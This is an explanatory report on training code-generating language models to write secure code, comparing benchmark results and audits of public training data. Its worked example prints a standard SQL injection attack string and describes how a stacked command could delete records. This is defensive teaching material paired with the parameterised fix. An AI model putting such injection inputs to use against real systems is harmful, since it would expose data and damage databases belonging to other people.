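# Training code generators to write security-conscious code, and where the training examples come from

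## What is security-conscious code, and how does a model learn to write code?

Security-conscious code does its job and also withstands deliberate misuse. Its author has considered who can send data to each part of the program, and has put defences where hostile data could arrive. A code generator, or code model, is a language model that writes computer code, either alone or as part of a coding agent, which lets the model edit files, run programs and act on the results. By default, code models often omit these defences, and public code, the most plentiful teaching material, also has many flaws. This report covers whether training can make the models write security-conscious code, and what they could learn it from.

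The question matters more as models write more of the world's software. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code outright, and that they had written about 27% entirely by hand. These figures are rough because developers reported their own shares in broad bands. With a third category, AI-assisted code, the averages add up to 112%. The agents' share was highest, at 54–55%, among developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are used to build much of the web. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its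 New Code* (2026).

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised productivity, but code review, in which a colleague reads a change and decides whether to approve it, became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study is not about security, but if reviewers' time is scarce, it helps a good deal if code already has its security defences in place when it reaches them.

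### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and trust boundaries

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner does not want. A flaw can be a vulnerability even if nobody has attacked it yet. The definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, mostly depend on whether someone could exploit the weakness. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, reproduces these definitions in its documentation.

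Two public lists with confusingly similar names track such flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular flaws in particular products. It has one record for each catalogued vulnerability, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, and covers only publicly disclosed flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw and grew out of CVE. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes how a forerunner of CWE organised more than 1,500 CVE records around roughly 290 types, because many separate incidents traced back to similar mistakes. MITRE, the American non-profit behind CWE, opened it to the public in 2006, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* now contains 956 weaknesses.

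MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting (CWE-79) first. In this flaw, a website displays a visitor's text in a way that makes other people's browsers run it as a program. SQL injection (CWE-89), the flaw in the worked example below, ranks second. SQL is the language programs use to communicate with databases.

Both flaws happen at a trust boundary, the point where data from an untrusted source enters a program or one of its parts. MITRE's *CWE-501* describes it as a line through the program that separates data anyone might have written, such as the contents of a web form, from data the program treats as trustworthy. Validation, which means checking that data has the form the program expects, lets data cross the line safely.

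### One function, written twice

Suppose a website has a page where a visitor types a name and sees that user's profile. Behind the page, a function looks up the name in a database. A first attempt in Python could look like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, bio FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The plus signs paste the name into the text of the command. When a visitor types `alice`, the database receives a command that ends in `WHERE name = 'alice'` and returns Alice's row. Now an attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

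```sql
SELECT id, bio FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true for every row and the function returns the whole table. MITRE's *CWE-89* shows the same attack on a table of items, then a worse one. If a database accepts several commands at once, the attacker can end the first with a semicolon and add a second that deletes the records. OpenStack's *Parameterize Database Queries* shows that replacing the plus signs with Python's formatting operator does not help, because the operator still puts the value into the command unprotected. Every version is vulnerable because the database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

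A parameterised query keeps them apart:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, bio FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The program sends the command and the name separately, so the name can no longer change the structure of the command and is used only as a value to compare. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for web security, explains that when given an attack string of this kind, the database searches for a user whose name is that entire string, quotation marks included. Presumably no such user exists, so the attacker gets nothing.

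The first version also fails for legitimate users with names like O'Reilly, because the apostrophe ends the name too soon and leaves a broken command. MITRE warns that stripping apostrophes from the input makes the attack harder but causes the program to record the wrong name. The lookup function would search for OReilly and find nobody. Such code could pass a security test without doing its job, so researchers who score generated code need to distinguish between two measures. The secure rate is the share of outputs that a test judges free of the flaw in question, calculated over either all outputs or only those that work. The secure-and-working rate is the share of all outputs that both do the task and are free of the flaw.

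Parameterised queries are only one of many defences a model needs to learn. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name, a column name or a sort order, and OWASP recommends that programs match those against a fixed list of permitted values. More seriously, a correctly written query can still fetch data that the visitor has no right to see. If the function returned home addresses, anyone could type a neighbour's name and get their address. To prevent this, the program must check that the visitor is authorised to see the data. Missing authorisation ranks fourth in MITRE's list.

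Developers can search for such flaws with a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it. According to MITRE, these tools typically model how data flows through a program and look for suspicious routes from a "source", where input enters, to a "sink", where it reaches something sensitive such as a database. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents a check of this type in the analyser CodeQL. *B608* describes a cruder check in Bandit, an analyser for Python, which looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from pieces and by default reports them with low confidence.

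Each method can fail on `find_user`. A search for suspicious strings flags the pasted query even if the pasted value is a constant that visitors can't change. A search for routes may find nothing if the function is alone in a file, because its three lines don't show where the name comes from. An exploit test avoids both problems by running the program, sending it the attack string and checking whether the whole table comes back. But it needs a program that runs, and it covers only the attacks its author thought of.

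### Defensive programming and its price

Defensive programming means writing code that checks its inputs and assumptions and behaves predictably when a check fails. It is easy to overdo. Each check takes a little time to run, and people spend rather more time reading, testing and updating it.

A badly chosen check can also hide the error it guards against. For example, a shop's program might have a function that returns the discount for basic, silver and gold members. Its author adds a fallback that gives any other level no discount. Later, a colleague introduces a platinum level and forgets to update the function. The program keeps running, platinum members pay full price, and nobody notices until they complain. Without the fallback, the program would have stopped at the first platinum sale with an error message pointing to the line at fault.

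Many programmers therefore treat errors from outside the program differently from errors within it. Users mistype dates, disks fill up, connections drop and attackers probe for weaknesses. A program should expect all this, refuse bad input and keep running, because if a malformed date could crash the server, anyone could crash it. But if a function receives a value that no correct part of the program would send, the program itself is wrong, and continuing may spread the damage. It should then stop and make the failure visible. Programmers often arrange this with an assertion, a line that states what must be true at that point and halts the program if it is false.

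"Visibly" here means visible to the developers. MITRE advises programmers to keep error messages short and put any necessary detail in a log, because an attacker can use a detailed message to refine the next attack.

### The same check in two places

The page that calls `find_user` might have this code behind it:

```python
def profile_page(request, db):
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    if not 1 <= len(name) <= 64:
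        return "Please enter a name of 1 to 64 characters.", 400
    return render_profile(find_user(db, name))
```

This is a public web handler, a function that runs whenever anyone on the internet requests the page. The third and fourth lines, which check the length, are essential because the request may contain no name or a million characters of rubbish, and no earlier code has checked it.

Now suppose that a code model repeats the length check at the top of `find_user`, which only `profile_page` calls. The second check can never catch anything, but it can do harm. If the site later allows names of up to 100 characters, a developer may update the check in `profile_page` and overlook the one in `find_user`, making people with long names impossible to find. *The Myth of Trust*, part of the coding guidance from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), gives the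 general rule that a program should validate data that crosses a trust boundary unless the code that produces the data guarantees that it is valid, as `profile_page` does here.

The helper should still use a parameterised query, because it adds no clutter and the handler's check does not replace it. OWASP cautions that validated data is not necessarily safe to paste into a query. For example, the name O'Reilly has eight characters and passes the length check, but its apostrophe breaks a query that it is pasted into.

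The redundant check can be justified because the guarantee that makes it unnecessary may not last. Another developer may call `find_user` from a second public page and forget to check the length there. MITRE observes that without well-maintained boundaries, programmers inevitably lose track of which data has been validated. Repeating the check can be sensible when a mistake would do serious harm and the check adds little overhead. An assertion is often the better compromise because it records the assumption for the next reader and raises an error when the assumption is violated.

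The right defence depends on where the data comes from and what other code has already guaranteed, so the same line can be essential in one function and unnecessary in another. These facts often lie outside the function, and sometimes outside the code altogether. According to SEI, the people who deploy an application must define its trust boundaries, because the components cannot specify how far to trust one another. A code model that sees only one file may therefore have to guess which checks are needed. Experiments can measure how often models write flawed code and how well they place their checks.

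### How developers train a code model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write code, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that these probabilities depend on.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through very large amounts of text and code. At every position, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. That is, it minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). The formula has no term for security. If seven in ten of the comparable lookup functions in the data pasted the name into the query, a model that predicted perfectly would give pasting a probability of about 70%. Developers could intervene at this stage by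 filtering flawed code out of the data or by adding secure code and writing about security. But hand-picked additions would make up a tiny share of the data, and filtering requires an automatic way to recognise flaws.

Fine-tuning is further training of the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests with good answers. It usually uses the same formula, applied to the tokens of the answer. A security example might pair a request for a lookup function with the parameterised version, which developers could take from the repair of a real vulnerability or have another model write. The method is simple, but it only shows the model what to write, not what to avoid. It also gives no special weight to the one line in a forty-line function that matters for security.

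A preference pair supplies the contrast. It consists of two answers to one request, one of them marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, the quantity to minimise for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log *p*(better)/*p*₀(better) − log *p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse) ] )

where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ the probability under the model as it was at the start, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point. If the two answers are the two versions of `find_user`, their identical opening cancels out, and the pressure falls from the query line onwards. The code before and after a real repair makes a natural pair. So do two of the model's own answers when an analyser has flagged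 only one.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model writes eight lookup functions. Three of them work and pass an exploit test, so they score 1, and the other five score 0. In a common form of the method, training compares each score with the group's average, 0.375, and makes the three more probable and the five less so. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The model learns security through the score, which may combine ordinary tests with an analyser or an exploit test, so it also learns flaws that the score misses. For example, a function that wrongly strips apostrophes from names gets full marks if no test includes a name like O'Reilly, and code with a needless check in every function gets full marks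 if the score doesn't penalise clutter.

A security prompt, an added instruction that tells the model to write secure code, is a simpler alternative to training. It changes no parameters and adds only a sentence, so training should at least work better.

Some training data also contains reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers, and developers can include examples of such thinking, called reasoning traces, alongside the code during fine-tuning. A trace for the profile page might include the fact that the name comes from a stranger's browser and that no earlier code has checked it. For `find_user`, the trace might explain that the function's only caller has already checked the name. Finished code rarely records that a check happened elsewhere, so a model that learns only from the code can't tell whether a missing length check is a sound decision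 or an oversight.

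## How secure is the code that models write when nobody mentions security?

When a request doesn't mention security, current models usually write working code, but it often contains a flaw that an attacker could use. The rate is hard to estimate. In tests published in 2026, the share of outputs that worked but had the flaw being tested for ranged from 13% for the best model in one study to more than half in another. Some of this variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from the tests, which use different tasks and detection methods and sometimes count different things under the same name.

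### Analysers and exploit tests

Most researchers have judged generated code with static analysers. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed nine 2025 studies of generated code, eight of which had used such tools. Static analysers can miss flaws because their rules describe what flawed code tends to look like, and one flaw can take many forms.

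*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with web redirects. A site that forwards visitors to an address they supply should first check that the address belongs to a permitted domain. One CodeQL rule looks for careless checks that use Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. It catches two flawed programs that use these operations, misses two others that make the same mistake in slightly different code, and flags one secure program. CyberSecEval, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring), includes 1,916 samples of vulnerable code, but its own analyser flags only 562 because it often fails on fragments with syntax errors or missing parts.

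Peng and colleagues built the CWEval benchmark to avoid these problems, using exploit tests instead of an analyser. Its 119 tasks cover 31 types of flaw in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives a function's name and inputs, with a comment on what the function should do, and writes the body. The comment never hints at security, but the task makes clear why security matters, for instance by stating that a user supplies an address. Earlier benchmarks sometimes left unclear whether the data crossed a trust boundary.

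Two sets of tests then run the finished function. One checks its ordinary behaviour. The other attacks it and records the outcome, such as whether a hostile input makes the program run past a time limit, read memory outside its bounds or change data in a database. Each task also has at least two working reference solutions, one that withstands the attack and one that does not. These confirm that the task can be solved securely and that a working solution can still be insecure.

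BaxBench tests function and security together on a larger scale. The model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, and the testers attack the backends that work. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, these attacks succeed against around half of the working backends.

Failing an exploit test is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than an analyser's warning, because the program has actually misbehaved. But CWEval's tasks were public before most current models existed, so some models may have seen them in training, which would inflate the newer models' scores.

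### One hundred outputs, three percentages

Even with perfect tests, "80% secure" could mean several things. Suppose that two models each write 100 versions of a function like `find_user`, and that testers sort the results as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Works, free of the flaw | 48 | 40 |
| Works, has the flaw | 32 | 10 |
| Broken, free of the flaw | 17 | 45 |
| Broken, has the flaw | 3 | 5 |
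| **Secure rate, all outputs** | 65% | 85% |
| **Secure rate, working outputs** | 60% | 80% |
| **Secure-and-working rate** | 48% | 40% |

Model B has a much higher secure rate than Model A, whichever outputs the testers count. But half of Model B's functions are broken, so it produces functions that are both useful and safe less often than Model A does. Broken code easily passes a search for flaws; for example, a lookup function that returns an empty list for every name will never leak the table.

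Some researchers report a functionality-security gap, which is the share of outputs that work minus the share that work securely. The gap is 32 percentage points for Model A and 10 for Model B. A narrow gap is good only if the share that work securely is high, because a model whose code never worked would have a gap of zero.

### How often analysers are wrong

To measure how closely analysers agree with people, Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 Python programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written, ten for each of 108 tasks. One reviewer checked every program for the flaw its task targeted. A second independently checked 108 of them and rarely disagreed with the first. The prompt had made GPT-4o criticise and revise its own code, so the programs were probably more secure than if it had been given a plain request.

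The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, passed 80% and 60%. Semgrep's figure was close to the reviewers' only because its errors cancelled out. It missed roughly 200 flawed programs and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms but caught only 34% of the flawed programs.

Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%, but the error rates they report imply about 63% and 68%. Neither set of figures is impressive, because a tool that flagged no programs would have agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time.

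An analyser can do much better with rules written for the test at hand. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL with 41 rules, 12 of them specific to the benchmark's scenarios, and found that it agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. The sample is small, and rules that fit one set of scenarios may not fit other code. Still, the result suggests that an analyser's reliability depends heavily on how well its rules match the task, so a pass rate from one analyser means little without some manual checking.

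### From Copilot to the models of 2026

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, a set of scenarios built around high-risk flaws. About 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites this result along with another early one, in which only 5 of 21 programs by ChatGPT were secure without further prompting. The paper also describes a test of Copilot's code, by the team behind the SecurityEval benchmark, in which the result depended heavily on the method. CodeQL, an automated analysis tool, found the target flaw in 18% of the samples, while people found it in 74%.

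*Beyond Passing Tests* summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant produced significantly more vulnerable code than people without one, but were more likely to think their code was safe.

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families, in three successive versions per family, with 100 attempts at each task and no security prompt. In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest, but none had closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Among the newest flagships, the share of outputs that worked but failed the attack ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. They left out Anthropic's Claude because Cannavale and colleagues had already followed four versions of Claude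 Sonnet on the same benchmark. That earlier study found that Claude Sonnet's gap had also narrowed significantly.

The gap between the working rate and the secure-and-working rate can understate progress, as it does for the Google models. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of outputs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were both secure and working rose from roughly 38% to 66%. The gap barely moved, but the share of working outputs with the flaw fell from about 44% to 30%. That 30% is close to the 29.2% that *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports for four open-weight models.

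These figures describe a single attempt. The researchers also estimated what would happen if a model could try several times. If *b* of 100 outputs for a task work and are secure, the chance that *k* outputs picked at random include at least one of them is

1 − C(100 − *b*, *k*) / C(100, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With ten good outputs, the chance is 10% for one attempt and over 99.9% for fifty. When Santos de Moura and colleagues allowed fifty attempts, the gap shrank in every family. So for many tasks a model can write the secure version but does so only some of the time, which is encouraging for training, because it is presumably easier to make an existing behaviour more frequent than to teach a new one.

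Log injection is an exception. A program has this flaw if it copies a visitor's text into its log unchanged, because the visitor can include a line break followed by a forged entry. Almost all the working outputs had this flaw, in every model family and every version. Except in some OpenAI models, the same was true of a related flaw that lets line breaks into the header of a web response. Both flaws can be fixed in a single step by removing the line breaks.

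Newer models can also introduce flaws that older ones avoided. For one task, the earlier models wrote code that searched a text for the caller's exact words. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treats those words as a regular expression, a pattern written in a compact notation. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that together exhaust the computer's resources. The gap did not narrow any further between OpenAI's flagships GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol.

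### Veracode's 62%

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has tested successive models since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four flaws. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and the company's own scanner looks for the flaw. The published results cover whether the code is syntactically correct but not whether it does the task, so the pass rate measures security and does not show how much of the code is useful.

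On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average pass rate had reached 62%, the first meaningful gain of the series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post that checks the arithmetic, gives the October scores by flaw. With the two earlier rounds of 2026, they look like this:

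| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

If each flaw has 20 tasks, the last two rows should be equal, but in October they are almost 12 points apart. Since July, the published average has risen by six points, while the mean of the four scores has risen by only about one. Vonk found that the individual scores of the 18 models average 62.1%, so the headline figure is right for those models. Vonk also found that Veracode gives no reason for the lower scores by flaw.

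The July results in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) are 56% overall, but 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones. An average can't be higher than both of its groups, so the breakdowns presumably cover a different set of models from the headline figure, perhaps all of the more than 100 that Veracode has tested over the years. If so, 18 new models would hardly change the breakdowns, and the three-point rise for cross-site scripting could hide a much larger one among the newest models.

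The exploit tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues are consistent with that. In CWEval, the cross-site scripting rate of OpenAI's flagship model fell to zero, but the benchmark covers some flaws with only one or two tasks, so a zero on those is weak evidence about other code. Nearly all models fail on log injection in both Veracode's tests and CWEval. Veracode attributes this to the difficulty of following data through a program, but in CWEval the flaw and its fix fit inside one function.

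The other comparisons in the October announcement also need care. Veracode tested 11 new models in July and 18 in October, so the average could rise without any model improving. Veracode compares the "record" of 73% with a previous high of 68%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored in July, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, which is less than the 1.25 points a single task is worth if each model answers 80 tasks once.

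Model rankings also vary between evaluations. In July, Veracode scored GPT-5.5 at 68% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index*, which scores models relative to one another, ranks them in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 74.5 and GPT-5.5 at 66.5.

Veracode also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Vonk, Veracode argued in an October post that a mid-range model with its scanner beats a top model without one. The figures could still be right, but the same scanner decides which code passes, and the 1,080-program review's findings about CodeQL and Semgrep are a reason to check the results by hand.

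Every task in Veracode's test offers an opportunity to introduce one of four flaws, whereas much ordinary code neither builds a query nor writes a visitor's text to a page or a log. The test therefore can't support Veracode's conclusion, in the spring, that nearly half of all AI-generated code has known vulnerabilities when nobody gives security guidance. CWEval and BaxBench also select security-sensitive tasks. The results of all three describe how models handle such work, and the share of flawed code in a whole program could be very different.

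### Working code in existing projects

A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov found worse results. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov set 200 tasks for four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation of models, but only 24–36% both worked and were free of the security flaw the task targeted. Checkmarx, which sells application security, funded the study and says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

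Gemini 3.1 Pro's secure-and-working rate was about 66% in the CWEval study but at most 36% in Kabanov's. Since the model is the same, the difference must come mostly from the tasks and the scoring. Kabanov drew the tasks from two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code and normally relies on an analyser, so its results may share that method's errors. In SusVibes, an agent has to add a feature to an open-source project at a point where the real project once had a vulnerability.

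*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a collection of 186 such tasks. An agent running the older Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 11.8% of them both correctly and securely. Of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. The tasks are hard partly because each was taken from a place where the original developers made a mistake. They are also closer than CWEval's tasks to the everyday work of coding agents, because the model has to fit its code into a large project that somebody else wrote.

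Kabanov then tried to improve the results without training. A prompt telling the model to follow security best practice added only 1 to 8 points on the tasks in existing projects. Asking first for a threat model (a written account of who might attack the program and how) raised the rate of secure, working code to 43–49%. A separate security review of the finished code brought it to 47–56%, but the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

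When Kabanov asked the models directly, they could often name the right defence. In several cases, a model described the defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version anyway. Teaching such models more facts about vulnerabilities might therefore achieve little, and they would instead need practice in applying these defences without being asked.

### Size, reasoning or training?

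Larger models write code that is at most slightly more secure. In Veracode's July report, large models averaged 53%, and medium and small models each averaged 51%. By October large models had reached 55%, according to Vonk, while small ones were still at 51%. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared flagships with smaller models of the same family and version. The gap did not differ significantly in 13 of 22 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was six months newer.

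The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Veracode found an average of 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the rest, and its spring update suggests that reasoning acts as an internal code review. But reasoning models also differ from the rest in many other ways, including age. In the CWEval study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, had the widest gap among the newest flagships, while DeepSeek's flagships ran without reasoning and still narrowed their gap by nine points over three versions. In Kabanov's study, asking a model to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. The results with threat models suggest that reasoning may help when the model applies it to the right question, but more reasoning does not guarantee more secure code.

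Some differences in how often code is vulnerable have little to do with the model. Models tended to take whichever route the library or the request made easiest. For code that checks a signed login token, Santos de Moura and colleagues found a flaw in 73% of working Go outputs and only 4% of working Python ones. Python's library requires the program to name the permitted signature algorithm before reading a token, so nearly every Python output did so. Python did worse when the task was to read YAML, a data format. The supplied code imported an unsafe loader, most models used it, and 80% of working outputs were vulnerable. None were vulnerable in JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default.

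Deliberate training for security could explain why some companies' models do better than others. Smith (2026), in *Why LLMs are plateauing*, suggested that OpenAI's tuning included secure code, but Smith, a Veracode executive, was guessing from the outside. Successive versions of a commercial model differ in size, data and training all at once, so researchers can't tell from a better score which change produced it. Santos de Moura and colleagues observe that vendors present new models mainly through functional results, and they recommend publishing security scores beside them. Those scores would show whether a version had improved. To show that training was the reason, researchers need to train one model on secure code and test it before and after, which they can do with open-weight models.

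## Why is public code a poor standard for secure code?

Code models learn to program mostly from code that people have published. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes how model developers collect this code, mainly from GitHub repositories, which are shared folders that hold a project's files and their history. One collection, The Stack, began with six terabytes of code in 358 programming languages. Companies often disclose little about their training data, so most of what researchers know about flaws in training data comes from open collections like The Stack.

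### Old versions and known flaws

Programmers repair a flaw by publishing a new version of the file, but the old version stays in the project's history and in earlier copies. A training set can therefore contain the flawed version years after the repair. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how often this happens in The Stack v2, a later edition. They looked up each file version in an archive of nearly all public projects and checked whether any project had since changed it. They counted a change as a repair if the programmer's note on it contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as the repair of a known vulnerability if the note contained a CVE number.

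About 17% of the 583 million file versions in the full collection had a newer version somewhere, and about 17% of those outdated versions had since received a bug fix. Even the smallest edition, which leaves out near-duplicates and low-quality files, contained 19,944 file versions that someone later changed while repairing a known vulnerability. These repairs covered 6,947 CVEs. The median date of the updates was June 2020, so many newer versions were available long before the collection appeared in 2024.

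Those 19,944 file versions are only about one in 4,400 of the edition's total. The count misses every repair whose note gives no CVE number and every undiscovered flaw. It may also include harmless files, because a repair often changes tests or documentation along with the flawed code. The audit shows that known flaws survive careful filtering, but not how common flaws are overall.

Static analysers give higher figures. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. It flagged 5% of the functions, including roughly 1% for security problems. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from another collection, and it flagged 6%. Some of the difference comes from what each tool counts as a security problem. For example, Bandit's warnings included web requests with no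 time limit, which Semgrep filed under good practice.

Both figures are shares of all functions, so they are a poor guide to what a model will write, however low they sound. Most functions never touch a database. When a model writes a lookup function, the result will reflect the comparable functions in its data, even if those make up only a thousandth of the collection. A more useful figure would be the share of flawed code among functions where the flaw was possible, which these audits did not set out to measure.

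Some public code was acceptable when it was written but has since become unsafe. Programs still use MD5 and SHA-1, two old methods of computing a short fingerprint of data, although attackers can now produce different data with the same fingerprint. Broken or risky cryptography is among the five most common security problems that Improta and colleagues found. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes the same problem with outdated library functions. One study it covers counted outdated function calls in public repositories and then found such calls in the code that models wrote.

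### Code that never had to face an attacker

People publish homework, experiments and small tools they wrote for themselves. Someone who writes a script to rename holiday photos can safely paste a file name into a command, because nobody else will choose the name. The same line becomes a vulnerability when a model repeats it in a web service that accepts files from strangers.

It is uncertain how much public code is of this kind. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58% of the file versions in the full collection were first versions that nobody had changed. They take this as a sign of little or no use, since the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors. They acknowledge that they have not tested this inference, and some short files may have needed no changes.

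Choosing popular projects does not solve the problem. GitHub users can star a project or make their own copy of it, called a fork. Jahanshahi and Mockus point to earlier work in which stars and forks appeared ineffective as filters for training data. In Xia and Alalfi's study, Bandit flagged 6% of the functions, even though they came from popular repositories. People usually star a project because they find it useful or interesting, which they can do without reading its code.

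Tests are not a much better standard for secure code, since the vulnerable version of `find_user` passes any test that looks up Alice. Ji and colleagues add that benchmarks for code models have often measured only whether code works, which may encourage model developers to put security second.

### What a file leaves out

Programmers rarely note in a file which attacks they had in mind, so a missing length check, as in `find_user`, may be a sound decision or an oversight.

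In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) studied functions from the datasets that researchers most often use to build vulnerability detectors. For more than 90% of them, nobody could tell whether the function made its program vulnerable without seeing other code. For example, one function in a machine-learning library divides by a number that its caller supplies, and crashes if the number is zero. An attacker can exploit this only if some caller lets a zero through. Many functions labeled "secure" would likewise have been vulnerable with a careless caller. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes further cases, including one where a function's security depends on what other parts of the program are doing at the same moment.

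Detectors nevertheless score well on these datasets. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it did about as well as the leading detectors. The labels evidently correlate with certain words, regardless of what the code does. A developer who used such a detector to clean a training set might therefore remove code because of the words it contains and leave vulnerable code in place.

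A careful reader can recover some of the missing information. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a tool that uses a language model to do this. It lists what a function does, infers what the developer must have assumed, judges whether each assumption is reasonable and works out when it would fail. In one example, a login function returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, presumably so that strangers can't find out who has an account. But it hashes the password, which is slow, only if the account exists, so the response time can reveal whether it does. In another example, a function checks that a payment belongs to the right site and has the right status before cancelling it, but doesn't check whose payment it is.

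CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, ten percentage points more than the best rival tool, but it also produced about eight reports for every vulnerability it found. Liu and Böhme counted the other seven as false alarms, though many seemed reasonable to them. A developer could work through the reports for a single program, but nobody could check them all for millions of files from unrelated projects. The evidence needed to settle a doubtful case may also be in another file or depend on how somebody runs the program.

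### Do the flaws reach the output?

When OpenAI introduced Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, in 2021, its researchers predicted that it would pick up "bad habits" from public code. They tested this by asking Codex models of several sizes to set up encryption, using five prompts and collecting about 30,000 answers. They counted only choices that experts agree are wrong. For RSA, which uses a pair of keys, they counted keys shorter than 2,048 bits. For AES, which encrypts data in blocks, they counted the use of a mode that turns identical blocks into identical output, which leaves patterns visible. The models often made these choices, and larger models were not clearly better, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

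The researchers also found that Codex tended to match the quality of the code in its prompt. It wrote worse code after three examples with subtle bugs than after three correct examples, and the difference grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as off-by-one errors, but a model that continues a file in the same style could presumably repeat the file's vulnerabilities too.

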